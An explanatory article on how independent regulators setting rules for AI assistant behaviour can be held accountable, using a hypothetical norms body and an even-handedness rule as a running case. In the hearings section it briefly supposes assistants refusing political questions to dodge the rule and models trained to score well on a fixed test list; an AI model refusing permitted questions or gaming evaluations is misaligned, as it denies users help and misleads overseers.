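# Accountability mechanisms for independent regulators that set norms for AI behaviour

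## What accountability means for a regulator kept at arm's length

An independent regulator is a public body that has its own legal powers and makes individual decisions without direction from ministers or legislators. Examples include central banks, competition authorities and broadcasting regulators. A legislature creates such a body by statute and gives it a purpose and a source of money, but a minister who dislikes a ruling cannot simply reverse it. Accountability mechanisms are the arrangements that still require the body to answer for its conduct. The usual ones are hearings before legislative committees, rules on who may dismiss or direct the regulator's members, duties to consult and to publish reasons, judicial review (a court's examination of whether the body acted lawfully), sunset clauses (under which a body, power or rule expires on a set date unless renewed) and external audits.

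Most of these arrangements developed around bodies that regulate prices, banks, medicines or airwaves. Governments have recently begun to set rules for how AI systems behave, particularly how assistants built on large language models (programs that generate text in reply to a user's request) talk to users. These rules can affect what an assistant tells a teenager about self-harm or a voter about abortion. Many citizens would not want the party in office to write them, or an unelected board to write them without having to explain its decisions.

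### Why legislatures delegate, and what it costs

Part of the case for delegation is expertise. A legislature doesn't have the staff or time to write detailed technical rules, and it moves too slowly to revise them whenever the technology changes. Appointing people who know the field and letting them decide takes less work.

Delegating to an independent body can also make a government's promises more credible. A government may sincerely promise low inflation, then be tempted to cut interest rates a few months before an election. Investors and unions expect this and discount the promise. They have more reason to believe it if a central bank that faces no election sets the interest rate. Political scientists call this credible commitment, and the theorist Giandomenico Majone applied the idea to European regulation. Majone (2000) argued that the growing politicisation of the European Commission,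 the EU's executive, threatened the credibility of its policies. He proposed delegating more powers to independent European agencies working in networks with national regulators.

Other decisions affect the governing party's own electoral chances. It would gain from drawing constituency boundaries or deciding how much airtime its opponents get, and many democracies give those decisions to someone else. Deciding how an AI assistant describes the government's record raises the same conflict of interest.

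Making a regulator independent breaks the ordinary chain of democratic accountability. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) describes a chain in which voters delegate to representatives, representatives to ministers, and ministers to civil servants, with each answerable to whoever delegated to them. An independent regulator is outside this chain or only weakly connected to it. When members of parliament complain about one of its decisions, the minister can truthfully reply that the decision was not hers. Giving the minister a power to overrule the regulator would repair the chain, but it would also bring back the temptation that the legislature wanted to remove. *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems* (Majone, 1998) treats accountability as a problem of institutional design. The problem is to find tools that let outsiders demand an answer without letting them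 dictate the decision.

### Bovens's definition, step by step

The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. In 1085 William I of England required property holders to render a count of what they owned, and royal agents listed the results in the Domesday Books. Now citizens expect the authorities to account to them. The term has also broadened. Bovens compared it to "a dustbin filled with good intentions", because writers use it for openness, fairness, efficiency and good government in general, and nobody can check whether a body has all of those.

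He proposed a narrower definition, whose conditions an observer can check. An actor is accountable to a forum when it must explain and justify what it has done, the forum can question and judge it, and it may face consequences as a result. A medicines regulator that approved a drug and later had to withdraw it can illustrate these conditions.

The actor is the regulator, or its head. The forum is the particular person or body to which the actor gives its account, such as a parliamentary committee, a court, an audit office or even a journalist. A forum need not be the actor's superior. The medicines regulator must answer to the courts, for example, although they did not appoint it and cannot set its policy. For independent regulators, this is the most useful point in the definition, because it means that a body without a superior can still be accountable.

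The regulator's obligation to account for its conduct may be formal, as when a statute compels its head to testify, or informal, as with a press briefing. Some bodies impose it on themselves by commissioning an audit. The regulator must report what it did, what procedure it followed and what the outcome was. After a failure it must also justify its conduct, so the head has to explain why the trial data looked good enough at the time. Advertising and general public information do not count. The forum must then be able to question the regulator, for instance about whether anyone in the agency had objected, and to approve or condemn its conduct.

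Scholars disagree about whether the last element, consequences, is necessary. Some hold that reporting, debate and judgement are enough. Bovens sided with those who also require that the actor could suffer for a bad verdict, even if no punishment follows. He argued that only this possibility separates being held to account from providing information without commitment. He preferred the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because forums sometimes reward actors, and because "sanctions" would exclude ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but are often effective.

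The consequences can come from a third party. Typically, an audit office exposes waste, parliament takes up the report and presses the minister, and the minister presses the head of the agency. But ministers have little power over an independent regulator, so the effect of a critical audit depends much more on what the legislature, the courts or the public can do directly.

Bovens identified two problems that any real public body will face. The first, which he called the problem of many eyes, is that a public body typically answers to political forums, courts, administrative overseers such as auditors, professional peers, and interest groups or clients, each with its own criteria. A court may find an action lawful that a committee finds outrageous. The second is the problem of many hands, in which so many people handle a decision that outsiders cannot tell who caused it. A forum can respond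 by holding the organisation liable as a unit, making the person at the top answer for everyone, treating every member as responsible for the whole, or working out each individual's share. Bovens thought the individual approach the fairest morally, but courts and auditors often turn to the organisation because they then don't have to establish who did what.

### Openness, consultation and control

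A regulator that publishes its minutes is transparent, but it becomes accountable only when a specific forum reads them, asks about them and can act on the answers. Bovens treated openness as a prerequisite for accountability rather than a substitute for it.

Responsiveness is also different from accountability. A regulator that consults widely and adjusts its draft to what people want may produce a wiser or more legitimate rule. But consultation takes place before the decision is made, and it does not require the regulator to justify that decision or face judgement on it. A regulator could be very responsive to those who took part, such as the firms with the largest legal departments, and never have to explain why.

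Anyone who can direct a regulator's conduct, whether by orders, money or legislation, has control over it. Accountability is one way to exercise control, and it works by requiring the regulator to explain its conduct. A minister's power to order a regulator to drop a rule is control without accountability, because the regulator must obey but has nothing to explain. The distinction matters here because independence rules out much control but leaves most accountability in place.

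In Bovens's scheme, officials give an account after they act, but he admitted that the distinction between before and after is not sharp. Officials who expect hostile questions at a later hearing adjust their decisions in advance. Some forums also demand the explanation early. Denmark's parliamentary committee on European affairs, his example, questions ministers before they leave for Brussels about the positions they mean to take there. A regulator's duty to publish a draft rule with its reasons works in a similar way. The draft stage alone is consultation, but the same documents become part of an account once a court can later examine whether the regulator really dealt with the objections.

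Accountability after the event suits mistakes that can be undone. If a rule has shaped millions of conversations about an election by the time a committee meets, the committee can censure the regulator but cannot rerun the election. There is a strong case for explaining such decisions in advance, despite the risk that those who hear the explanation will treat it as a chance to veto the decision.

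A body can meet all of Bovens's conditions and still govern badly. He treated the quality of an accountability arrangement as a separate question and offered three standards for judging it: whether it lets citizens and their representatives monitor those in power (the democratic perspective), whether it prevents abuse of power (the constitutional perspective), and whether it helps the body improve (the learning perspective). These standards can conflict. Public blame helps with monitoring but often hinders learning, because officials who fear it hide their mistakes.

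### Agents and trustees

What a regulator should have to explain depends on what kind of delegate it is. The standard account, Majone's *Two Logics of Delegation* (2001), distinguishes delegation for efficiency from delegation for credibility.

When a legislature delegates for efficiency, it is a principal that knows what it wants and hires an agent to do it more cheaply. It worries that the agent knows more than it does and may shirk or pursue its own aims. It can respond by requiring frequent reports, controlling the budget, appointing sympathetic people, and overruling or dismissing the agent. The legislature judges the agent by whether it does what the legislature wants, even if that has changed since the agent was hired.

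When a legislature delegates power to make a commitment credible, it cannot keep directing the body that receives the power. A central bank that must follow the government's current wishes, for example, does not make the commitment credible. The legislature needs a trustee, like someone who manages property for a child under a will. The trustee owes loyalty to the purpose of the trust and to its beneficiaries, and once the trust exists, the person who set it up cannot instruct the trustee. The trustee must still answer for whether it kept to the purpose, took care, stayed free of conflicts of interest and can give reasons. Courts, published reasons, secure tenure and outside audit fit this relationship, but budget threats and dismissal at will destroy it. In a companion article, *Nonmajoritarian Institutions and the Limits of Democratic Governance*, Majone (2001) argued that this fiduciary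 principle should be central to how bodies outside electoral control are governed.

Legislatures do not necessarily leave trustees freer than agents. Franchino (2002) analysed 601 provisions of secondary EU legislation that delegated powers to the European Commission. He classified them by Majone's two logics, credibility (which calls for a trustee) and efficiency (which calls for an agent), and compared the powers granted with the statutory constraints attached. To his surprise, constraints were in general associated more with credibility-based delegation than with efficiency-based delegation. Legislators may distrust trustees. Another explanation, which seems at least as plausible, is that a legislature that gives up the right to instruct a regulator later has more reason to write limits into the statute at the start. Correlations in one body of law cannot settle which explanation is right,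 but they do show that a regulator can be a trustee and still be constrained.

Problems arise when people disagree about whether a regulator is an agent or a fiduciary. Skogstad (2008) found this in the EU's regulation of genetically modified organisms, where fiduciary principles had prevailed in a process that was supposed to earn its legitimacy by respecting agency principles. The two sets of principles carried different ideas of political accountability. In such a dispute, one side can correctly cite the regulator's scientific care while the other correctly cites its indifference to what elected governments want.

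The trustee model has a weakness too, because it needs a purpose clear enough for outsiders to recognise when the trustee has betrayed it. Price stability comes close, because anyone can look up the inflation rate. Fairness between political opinions is far less clear, and a trustee that drifts toward one camp may sincerely believe it has stayed in the middle.

### A norms body and one rule

Suppose a legislature creates an independent regulator, the norms body, and empowers it by statute to set rules on how AI systems behave. No regulator exists in quite this form, but a hypothetical one makes it possible to apply each mechanism to the same case. Suppose also that the norms body adopts an even-handedness rule requiring AI assistants asked about a contested political question to present the main positions fairly and not volunteer a view of their own.

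The agent model fits this body badly because its principal would be a legislature whose majority has a stake in nearly every question the rule covers. The trustee model fits better, though it faces the difficulty about vague purposes. A sensible statute would probably mix them. The legislature could keep ordinary control over the body's size, budget and the range of products it covers, but treat the body as a trustee when it decides what even-handedness requires. The legislature could still repeal or amend the rule by statute, but it would have to do so by an open vote rather than by private pressure on the chair.

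The rule goes through several steps before it affects a user, such as someone who asks whether the voting age should fall to sixteen. The norms body publishes the rule, perhaps with guidance on what counts as "contested" and which positions count as "main". The developer's staff then turn it into a specification, a written description of how the company wants its model to behave. They might write that on questions where informed citizens weigh values differently, the model should put each main position in terms its supporters would accept, and give a verdict only if the user asks for one. Allowing a verdict on request would be the company's own choice, since the rule forbids only volunteering a view.

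The developer then trains the model. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a very large body of writing and picks up whatever slant that writing has. In post-training, the developer shows it example answers and has human or automated graders score its attempts against the specification. Training then adjusts the model's numerical parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. This gives the model a tendency to follow the rule, not a stored copy of it, and the tendency may hold more firmly for a calm question about the voting age than for an angry one about immigration. Once the product is in use, the developer places standing instructions (a system prompt) before each conversation and adds filters. Businesses that build services on the model may add their own instructions.

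In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), Russell Vought, who directs the White House Office of Management and Budget, told federal agencies what to request from companies that sell them language models. At a minimum, agencies must ask for the acceptable use policy, summary documents on the model, resources for users, and a channel for complaints about biased outputs. An agency that needs more assurance may ask about training steps that affect factual accuracy, system prompts, content filters, red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad outputs), and the vendor's own bias tests, such as those using paired prompts on political topics. It may also ask what a reseller has changed. Vought warned that an agency buying through an intermediary will learn only as much as the developer is willing to share.

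A norms body would face the same limit, and here the problem of many hands becomes serious. If the answer about the voting age is slanted, the regulator can blame the developer's specification, the developer can blame the grading contractor or the business customer's instructions, and the customer can blame the model. Majone raised a similar complaint about European risk regulation, according to a European Commission record of a discussion with him. Scientists made discretionary choices that the Commission lacked the expertise to assess, so it was unclear who would take final responsibility if something went wrong. He preferred to have the head of an agency answer for the whole process. That would work inside the norms body, but it cannot make the chair responsible for a company's grading rubric. A statute would have to state whether the body is accountable for the wording of its rule, its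 supervision of developers, or the answers that users receive.

### Who sets comparable rules now

Of the public bodies that now set rules for AI behaviour, only Australia's eSafety Commissioner and Britain's Ofcom are legally independent regulators. The others are part of an executive or, in China, of a party-state. Neither independent regulator has a rule requiring AI to be even-handed, and the texts closest to such a rule come from the bodies least independent of politics.

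The eSafety Commissioner holds a statutory office under Australia's Online Safety Act. Industry associations draft codes under the Act, and the Commissioner may register a code only if satisfied that it provides "appropriate community safeguards". In *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide*, an eSafety statement on six codes registered in 2025, Commissioner Julie Inman Grant described companion chatbots that talk sexually with children and allegedly encourage self-harm. The codes took effect on 9 March 2026, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million per breach (MLex, 2026). Their requirements vary with risk. According to AAP's *Crackdown on lawful but awful content to protect kids*, chatbots that advertise sexual conversation must check ages, whereas general assistants such as ChatGPT need only safeguards that keep conversations from turning sexual or encouraging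 self-harm. Accountability is complicated because the Commissioner must answer for accepting codes that industry wrote. She answers to Parliament, whose committees can question her, and to courts and tribunals when companies challenge her decisions.

On 25 November 2026 Australia's Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act, which sets minimum safety standards for online services, including AI chatbots, with fines of up to 5% of a company's global revenue. The bill passed by 97 votes to 43 in the lower house and 36 to 23 in the Senate, and the opposition leader, Angus Taylor, promised to repeal what he called "a blank check for political censorship" if his party wins the 2028 election (ABC News, *Australia passes online safety law*, 2026). During the bill's passage the lower house also voted to treat chatbots as harmful if they simulate emotional intimacy and encourage children to depend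 on them instead of people (Telecompaper, *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*). Earlier in November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had announced a separate regulator for companies that build the most advanced AI. Its planned standards include independent evaluation of models, security controls and rapid notice of incidents (Xinhua, *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers*, 2026). How far ministers will be able to direct this regulator depends on legislation still to come.

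Ofcom, the British communications regulator, is a statutory corporation separate from any ministry. Under the Online Safety Act 2023 it writes codes of practice for online services, which a minister lays before Parliament. As passed, the Act reached chatbots only in certain roles, for example when they search the web or let users share content with each other. Ofcom's older work on broadcasting is in some ways a closer precedent for the norms body. British law requires due impartiality in broadcast coverage of political controversy and bars the company that provides a channel from using its programmes to express its own opinions on such matters. This is very nearly the even-handedness rule applied to television. Broadcasts are easier to review, though, because the regulator can watch a recording of what everyone saw, while an assistant gives each user a different answer.

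The EU's AI Office is legally part of the European Commission, which created it in 2024 inside one of its departments. It supervises providers of general-purpose models under the AI Act, mainly on documentation, copyright and large-scale risks, and not on political balance. The EU treaties make the Commission independent of national governments, but nothing makes the Office independent of the Commission. The Office's officials answer to a commissioner, and the Commission as a whole answers to the European Parliament, which can force it to resign.

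In the United States, the federal government has acted as a customer. An executive order of July 2025, which Vought's memorandum carries out, requires language models bought by federal agencies to be neutral and nonpartisan. It also requires that developers not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. This second requirement is narrower than the even-handedness rule because it doesn't cover unintentional slant. The order also shows why one might want a regulator at arm's length from the government. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) quotes the order as giving "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion programmes, which the administration opposes) as its example of an ideological dogma. The president's own staff, who answer to him, wrote the guidance.

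Critics have objected to both the wording of the neutrality requirement and the way compliance is checked. EPIC, an American privacy group, and its coalition partners argued that a draft contract clause left "ideological neutrality" undefined and open to political misuse. Hickok (2026) criticised Vought's memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, has since issued a clause that took effect on 19 October 2026 and drops most of the language about unbiased principles. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity, although the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". A day later the Pentagon sent its buyers templates for enforcing the original principles and told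 them that compliance was mandatory. A company selling to both therefore faces two versions of the neutrality requirement from the same administration.

China's rules are the most direct about values. In 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China and other ministries issued measures that require generative AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". The Administration also serves as the office of a Communist Party commission on cyberspace. It answers quite strictly to the party leadership, but the public has no independent forum in which to contest the values.

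For most users in most countries, the detailed rules still come from the developers. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec and Anthropic a constitution for its Claude models, and both include defaults close to the even-handedness rule. The companies can change these texts when they like. Because the texts are public, outsiders can compare an assistant's answers with the stated intention, and a company that misleads its customers may face action under consumer protection law. Directors and investors can also demand explanations, chiefly on behalf of the company. But no public forum has a general right to ask a developer why its specification takes a particular position on a contested question, or to impose consequences if the answer is poor. By Bovens's test, the developers are therefore only weakly accountable for these norms, although they are transparent about them.

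## Legislative hearings and reporting duties

A legislature that has given power to an independent regulator can still summon the regulator's leaders and question them in public. Hearings are the most visible part of a longer process that begins with the regulator's own reports and, if it works, leads the regulator to change what it does.

### From the annual report to the follow-up

Statutes commonly require a regulator to send the legislature an annual report with its accounts, main decisions and some performance measures. The regulator chooses much of the content, which limits the report's value as evidence. Andreas Kokkinis, a legal scholar, told an inquiry by the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee that such reports do not always give clear, comparable or verified information. In its report on the inquiry, *Who watches the watchdogs?* (2024), the committee wanted outsiders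 to scrutinise the performance measures as well as the results, since a regulator that picks its own measures can pick ones that make it look good.

A legislative committee may open an inquiry. It announces what it will examine and invites written evidence from companies, consumer groups, academics and the regulator. Its staff use this material to prepare questions, which the regulator's chair and chief executive answer in public. The committee then publishes findings and recommendations, and the regulator or the responsible minister replies. Some months later the committee should check whether the promised changes have happened.

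The cycle of reports and hearings meets most of Bovens's definition of accountability, but it is uncertain whether the regulator will face consequences. A British select committee cannot fine a regulator or order it to change a rule, so Kokkinis called the system a weak form of accountability. Publicity still has some influence. Patricia Hodgson, a former chair of Ofcom, told the Lords committee that annual sessions with a House of Commons committee affected how Ofcom thought about its business plan.

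Well-prepared witnesses can get through the oral session without revealing much. In *Parliament and Regulators*, a presentation for the British think tank the Institute for Government, Gill (2025) quoted one person as saying that regulators send someone "as boring and bland as possible" to avoid headlines. Another said that members jump between questions and do not push very thoroughly. A committee can learn more by letting one member pursue a subject to the end and by demanding the key documents beforehand.

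Follow-up is often the weakest step. *Watchdogs (Industry and Regulators Committee Report)* (2024), Hansard's official record of a House of Lords debate, records Lord Cromwell, a member of the committee, saying that inquiries rush on to the next pressing matter. Lord Hollick, the committee's former chair, added that without regular reviews each inquiry has to start from scratch.

After the financial crisis, the Commons Treasury Committee placed specialist advisers inside the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's main financial regulator, to review its reports on the failings of the Royal Bank of Scotland (in 2011) and HBOS (in 2013). The advisers had access to papers and staff and read the drafts. Andrew Tyrie, who chaired the committee and so was not a neutral judge, later argued that they had considerable influence on the reports. Without such access, committee members have little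 chance of learning what a regulator left out.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

Committees cannot examine everything, so they need a way to choose. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two methods. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators inspect an agency's work on their own initiative. In "fire alarm" oversight, they set up procedures that help citizens and interest groups spot and report problems, and they act when a complaint arrives.

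McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators who want re-election prefer "fire alarm" oversight, in which other people do much of the work of looking for problems, and the problems that reach Congress are the ones that matter to constituents and organised groups. A shortage of routine inspections therefore need not mean that Congress has abandoned oversight. But someone still has to respond when a problem is reported. Hall and Miler (2008) pointed out that procedures reduce but do not remove the need for individual legislators to intervene in agency decisions, and that the procedures occasionally depend on such interventions.

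An alarm also depends on someone who notices the harm, can tell where it came from and has a reason to complain. A parent who finds a chatbot's sexual messages on a child's phone meets all these conditions. Someone who asks an AI assistant whether the voting age should fall to sixteen, and gets a subtly slanted answer, probably meets none of them. They see only their own answer, which may look reasonable by itself, with the slant appearing only when someone compares thousands of answers. If the answer leans toward their own opinions, they may think it unusually fair and see no reason to complain.

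Political parties and campaign groups could run such comparisons and report problems on users' behalf, but the complaints would come disproportionately from groups that can afford the testing. Developers would complain too, and they know exactly what compliance costs them. A committee that waited for complaints about the norms body would hear much more about strict enforcement than about lax enforcement.

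Routine "police patrol" oversight is the better method for finding slant that users cannot see. The norms body would test assistants on a schedule, and the committee would examine the results every year even if nobody had complained. However, a fixed list of test questions does not cover new controversies, and developers may train their models to do well on it. The norms body would still need a complaints channel for problems its tests miss, and developers' employees who report those problems would need legal protection.

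### Britain's gaps in routine scrutiny

In Britain, parliamentary committees mostly scrutinise regulators after someone, often a newspaper, raises a problem. The Institute for Government told the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee that, according to its draft research, committees took no evidence from 36 of 116 statutory regulators between 2020 and 2023. Its final report, *Parliament and regulators*, put the share that had escaped scrutiny since the 2019 election at almost a third. The Lords committee had itself examined only seven of about 90 regulators in three years. It concluded that scrutiny tended to be ad hoc and to follow events.

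Oversight can miss harm that builds up slowly while the most visible measure of performance looks good. In Lord Cromwell's account, water regulators largely left the companies alone as long as water was cheap, clean and plentiful. Meanwhile, the companies put off long-term investment and discharged sewage. By the time campaigners, journalists and the committee's own inquiry exposed the problem, the repairs would take perhaps 25 years. Hidden slant in AI systems could build up in the same way.

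The committee proposed a permanent body, the Office for Regulatory Performance, to help Parliament examine regulators routinely. Like the National Audit Office, which audits public spending, it would answer to Parliament and draw its funding from Parliament's budget. Its specialist staff would publish assessments for committees to use in hearings. Julia Black, the law professor who suggested the name, wanted the office to judge whether each regulator met its statutory objectives and to look at whole systems of regulation.

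Some witnesses doubted that another body would help. Meg Hillier, then chair of the Commons Public Accounts Committee, accepted that there was a gap but feared that existing overseers would stop treating the oversight of regulators as their job. The UK Regulators Network, which represents regulators, thought committees could adapt their existing tools. Charles Randell, a former chair of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), wanted stronger parliamentary scrutiny but did not believe another layer would improve the FCA's performance. These objections have more force for a financial regulator, which already faces many overseers, than for one that no committee has called to give evidence in years. The National Audit Office could not easily fill the gap either. Its head said it lacked the resources to audit every major regulator even once every three years.

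The Conservative government replied in May 2024 with reforms that needed no legislation, and lost power that summer. In the September debate, the new Labour government's minister, Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, said the government would consider the issues afresh. She also said its planned Regulatory Innovation Office would not be the independent oversight body the committee wanted, although Lord Hollick had hoped it might take on the task (both statements are in Hansard).

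Parliament had meanwhile been moving toward closer scrutiny of financial regulators. A 2023 Act provided for committees to examine the regulators' consultations, and the Lords created one in January 2024. By June 2026 its chair, Baroness Noakes, was warning that a new Financial Services and Markets Bill would undo part of this. Sellers, in *The committee scrutinising your regulator just had its powers removed*, reported her complaint that the bill dropped the requirement for the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, to explain their actions to parliamentary committees. She acknowledged that the government may not have intended this. The bill also gave ministers a new power to steer the regulators. Together, these changes would strengthen the executive and weaken Parliament. According to UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]*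 (2026), the bill reached the Commons on 15 September and was still going through Parliament in late November.

A cheaper reform would be to set a minimum frequency for hearings. Gill recommended that the relevant Commons committee hold a general session with every regulator at least once in each parliament, or explain why it had not. That would be progress for most regulators but far too infrequent for a norms body, because a parliament can last five years and developers replace their models every few months. An annual session, with the latest test results published beforehand, would be a better minimum.

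### Whether hearings change what agencies do

More hearings are worth having only if agencies respond to them. *Congress in the Administrative State* (Feinstein, 2018) was the first large quantitative test of whether they do. Feinstein collected 14,431 failings by US agencies between 1991 and 2012 from reports by inspectors general, lists of management challenges by the Government Accountability Office (Congress's audit body) and newspaper editorials. For each, he recorded whether Congress held a hearing on the subject within a year and whether criticism of the same agency on the same subject reappeared in the year after that.

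Congress may choose problems that are unusually easy or hard to fix, which would bias a simple comparison, so Feinstein paired each failing that led to a hearing with a similar one that did not. The pairs matched exactly on subject and two-year Congress, and as closely as possible on nine other factors, including press attention and the political alignment of agency, committee and chamber. The failing recurred in 33.3% of cases with a hearing and 40.9% of cases without, a gap of 7.6 percentage points, or a relative reduction of 18.5%.

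An agency may only partly fix the problems raised at a legislative hearing. In February 2002 members of a House subcommittee criticised the federal road safety agency for delays in building a system to collect data on vehicle defects and in issuing a rule requiring cars to warn drivers about underinflated tyres. The agency finished the first phase of the data system later that year. It also issued a tyre rule, but a court struck the rule down as too weak, and the agency was still working on a replacement in September 2004.

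Feinstein's result has weaknesses that matter for a norms body. Matching cannot remove unmeasured differences, such as a failing's importance to donors. He also counted a problem as recurring only if the critics mentioned it again, which they might not do even if it continued. He tested the most politically salient failings separately. This group includes rulemaking and an agency's posture toward the industry it regulates, and an even-handedness rule would belong in it. The estimated reduction for the group was 14.6%, but the margin of error included zero.

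*Efficacy of Congressional Oversight* (Ban and Hill, 2025) avoids the problem of counting criticisms by measuring improper payments, which are payments an agency should not have made or made in the wrong amount. US agencies audit samples of their payments to estimate the improper share, which both political parties want to reduce. The study compared agencies before and after their officials testified about improper payments, using agencies without hearings to account for general trends. After a hearing, the share fell by about 0.1 percentage points a year for agencies, and by about 0.17 points in a separate analysis of individual programmes.

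The average rate in 2021 was 5.9%, so the agency estimate implies that ten years of improvement would lower it by only about one percentage point. In an alternative model, the rate fell by an average of 1.5 points in the years after a hearing, a less trivial drop. But a third method, designed to avoid a known bias that arises when agencies have hearings at different times, gave very imprecise results and did not indicate a substantial effect. Ban and Hill concluded that hearings help a little.

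The two studies are easier to reconcile considering what an agency has to do in response. It can finish overdue work by moving staff, whereas fixing a payment system takes years of new software and training. A hearing could probably get the norms body to publish overdue guidance, but it is much less likely to reduce slant in models that other organisations train.

One explanation for why hearings work, even though the committee cannot punish anyone, is that they give the agency information about what may follow. *A signaling theory of congressional oversight* models the relationship as a bargaining game in which the agency does not know how determined the committee is to pass a bill overruling it. Hearings take effort, so holding one can show resolve. In one equilibrium, every kind of committee behaves alike and the agency learns nothing, but in others the agency can sort committees into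 more and less determined groups and decide how much to concede.

The same threat can also discourage hearings, because only the full Congress can legislate and a committee that draws attention to an agency may provoke a law that the committee dislikes. Feinstein found that hearings were rarer when a committee's preferences differed from those of its chamber. He recommended committees that resemble the whole legislature, and more than one committee for each agency. He also found in *Designing Executive Agencies for Congressional Influence* that agencies whose leaders need Senate confirmation received more attention from congressional overseers. A legislature could apply these lessons to a norms body, although parliamentary committees elsewhere may have less leverage than those of Congress, which controls spending and does not depend on the executive for its majority.

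### Policy questions and pending cases

A committee that can influence a regulator can also misuse that influence. Members may properly ask why the regulator adopted a policy, how it sets priorities and whether a past decision was sound. But if they press it to say how it will rule in an open case, they are trying to shape the ruling.

If the norms body is investigating a developer whose assistant allegedly slants its answers on immigration, a committee member may ask how many investigations are open, how long they usually take and what standard of proof applies. She should not declare the developer guilty or ask whether the body's chair intends to fine it. The chair should decline to discuss the merits and offer to explain the decision once the body has made it.

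Legislators can undermine enforcement when they press a regulator about a case it has yet to decide. In 1955, US senators who wanted stronger action against Pillsbury, a flour company, questioned the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission at length about an interim ruling in a merger case against the company and told him that the ruling was wrong. The Commission later ordered Pillsbury to sell businesses it had bought. In *Pillsbury Co. v. FTC* (1966), a federal appeals court set the order aside because the senators had intruded on the Commission's reasoning while the case was still pending.

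American courts give legislators more freedom to lobby an agency when it is writing a general rule. In *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), an appeals court upheld limits on power-station pollution although a senator from a coal state had privately pressed officials about them. The court held that members of Congress may argue for their constituents as long as they do not push the agency to rely on factors the statute excludes. This test works less well for rules about political speech, because a legislator who lobbies over the meaning of "contested" or "main positions" may be seeking an advantage for her own party.

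Much contact between legislators and agencies takes place outside hearings. Exploratory data in *Keeping tabs on the executive* (Selin and Moore, 2023) suggest that Congress oversees agencies more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. A letter or private briefing can be a good way to get an explanation, but it becomes improper pressure when the legislator seeks a particular result in an open case, or hints that the regulator's budget or the chair's reappointment depends on the answer. Private calls are especially hard to police because other members and the public cannot see what the legislator asked for. A statute could require the norms body to log every contact from a legislator about a rule or a case and to publish the log, delaying entries only where publication would harm an investigation.

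### The even-handedness rule before a committee

Suppose the chair of a norms body appears before a committee a year after the body's even-handedness rule takes effect. Members could start by asking why the body treats the voting age as contested but not the safety of vaccines, which positions it left out as too marginal to count as "main", and who decided. They could also ask whether assistants have begun to refuse political questions, since refusing is an easy way for a developer to avoid breaking the rule.

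The body's remit is also a proper subject for hearings, because the legislature sets it. Hughes (2026), in *FCA pressed by Lords over regulating ChatGPT*, reported that British peers had challenged the FCA, a financial regulator, over whether AI platforms such as ChatGPT should come within its remit. A committee might similarly ask the norms body whether the rule should cover companion chatbots or voice assistants in cars.

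Legislators may want to present screenshots of an AI assistant's answers at hearings. A screenshot of a slanted answer shows that the assistant can produce one, but not how often it does. Screenshots of answers without slant prove even less. If 3% of an assistant's answers were slanted, a legislator who asked ten separate questions would have about a 74% chance of seeing no slant (0.97^10). Across millions of users, the same rate would still produce a very large number of slanted answers.

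The committee would need results from a large set of questions chosen in advance, including mirrored requests such as the best case for a policy and the best case against it. Each result should include the date and the model version, and the committee's advisers should have the full answers so they can rescore them. The committee should also see how many complaints the norms body received, what it did about them and its reasons in closed cases. Developers will object to publishing their internal specifications or training records, but specialist advisers could read these in confidence, as the Treasury Committee's advisers did inside the Financial Services Authority.

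Committee members have a conflict of interest that better evidence does not remove. When they question a medicines regulator, they mostly want what the public wants, which is safe drugs. When they question a regulator of AI behaviour, they have a personal stake, because an assistant that describes a politician's record kindly to millions of voters may help her keep her seat. Balancing the committee between parties solves only part of the problem, since established parties share an interest in keeping new rivals off the list of "main" positions.

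Legislators have used hearings for electoral purposes before. Ban and Hill noted that many observers saw the House inquiry into the 2012 attack on the US consulate in Benghazi as an effort to discredit Hillary Clinton while she was seeking the presidency. Ban and Hill studied improper payments partly because the subject attracts little grandstanding. Their modest positive result therefore comes from a setting where honest oversight is much easier than it would be in a hearing on how AI describes politicians.

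Some procedural rules would reduce the danger. An opposition member could chair the committee, as on the Commons Public Accounts Committee, and independent advisers could choose the test questions. The norms body could report results in the same format for every party, including those with no seats. A member who objects to what an assistant says about her should have to complain through the public channel and stay out of the committee's questioning on that subject. The committee could still ask how the norms body handles complaints from politicians and whether it upholds them more often than other complaints.

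## Removal, directions and executive review

Legislators can question a regulator or press it privately to change its position. Presidents and ministers often have stronger powers, and may be able to dismiss the regulator's members, order it to change a rule, or delay a draft before publication.

Dismissal can be part of accountability, since Bovens's definition requires that a bad verdict may have consequences. A minister who may dismiss a chair only for cause (on grounds listed in the statute) has to name the chair's failing and usually hear her reply, and a court can check whether the ground was real. A minister who may dismiss her at will can skip all of this, and removing her without asking her to explain anything is control rather than accountability.

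### What each power can change

| Power | What it lets an executive change | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Who makes future decisions | As terms expire, often over years |
| Dismissal for cause | A member who has failed in a way the statute lists | Weeks or months, longer if she sues |
| Dismissal at will | Any member, and so the majority | A day, plus the time needed to install successors |
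| Binding direction | The text of a rule or the result of a case | Days or weeks |
| Statement of priorities | What the regulator works on first | Months, if the law requires consultation |
| Central review of drafts | The wording of new rules, and whether they appear at all | Weeks or months for each draft |

Staggered terms limit how quickly an executive can replace a regulator's members, unless it can dismiss them at will. If a body has five members with five-year terms and one term ends each year, a new government needs about three years to appoint a majority, provided nobody leaves early.

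Central review has no direct effect on rules already in force, but it can stop a regulator from updating them. That would hurt a norms body more than most regulators, because a rule written for text chatbots may fit voice assistants badly a year later. If a reviewer holds back the revision, the existing rule becomes less effective.

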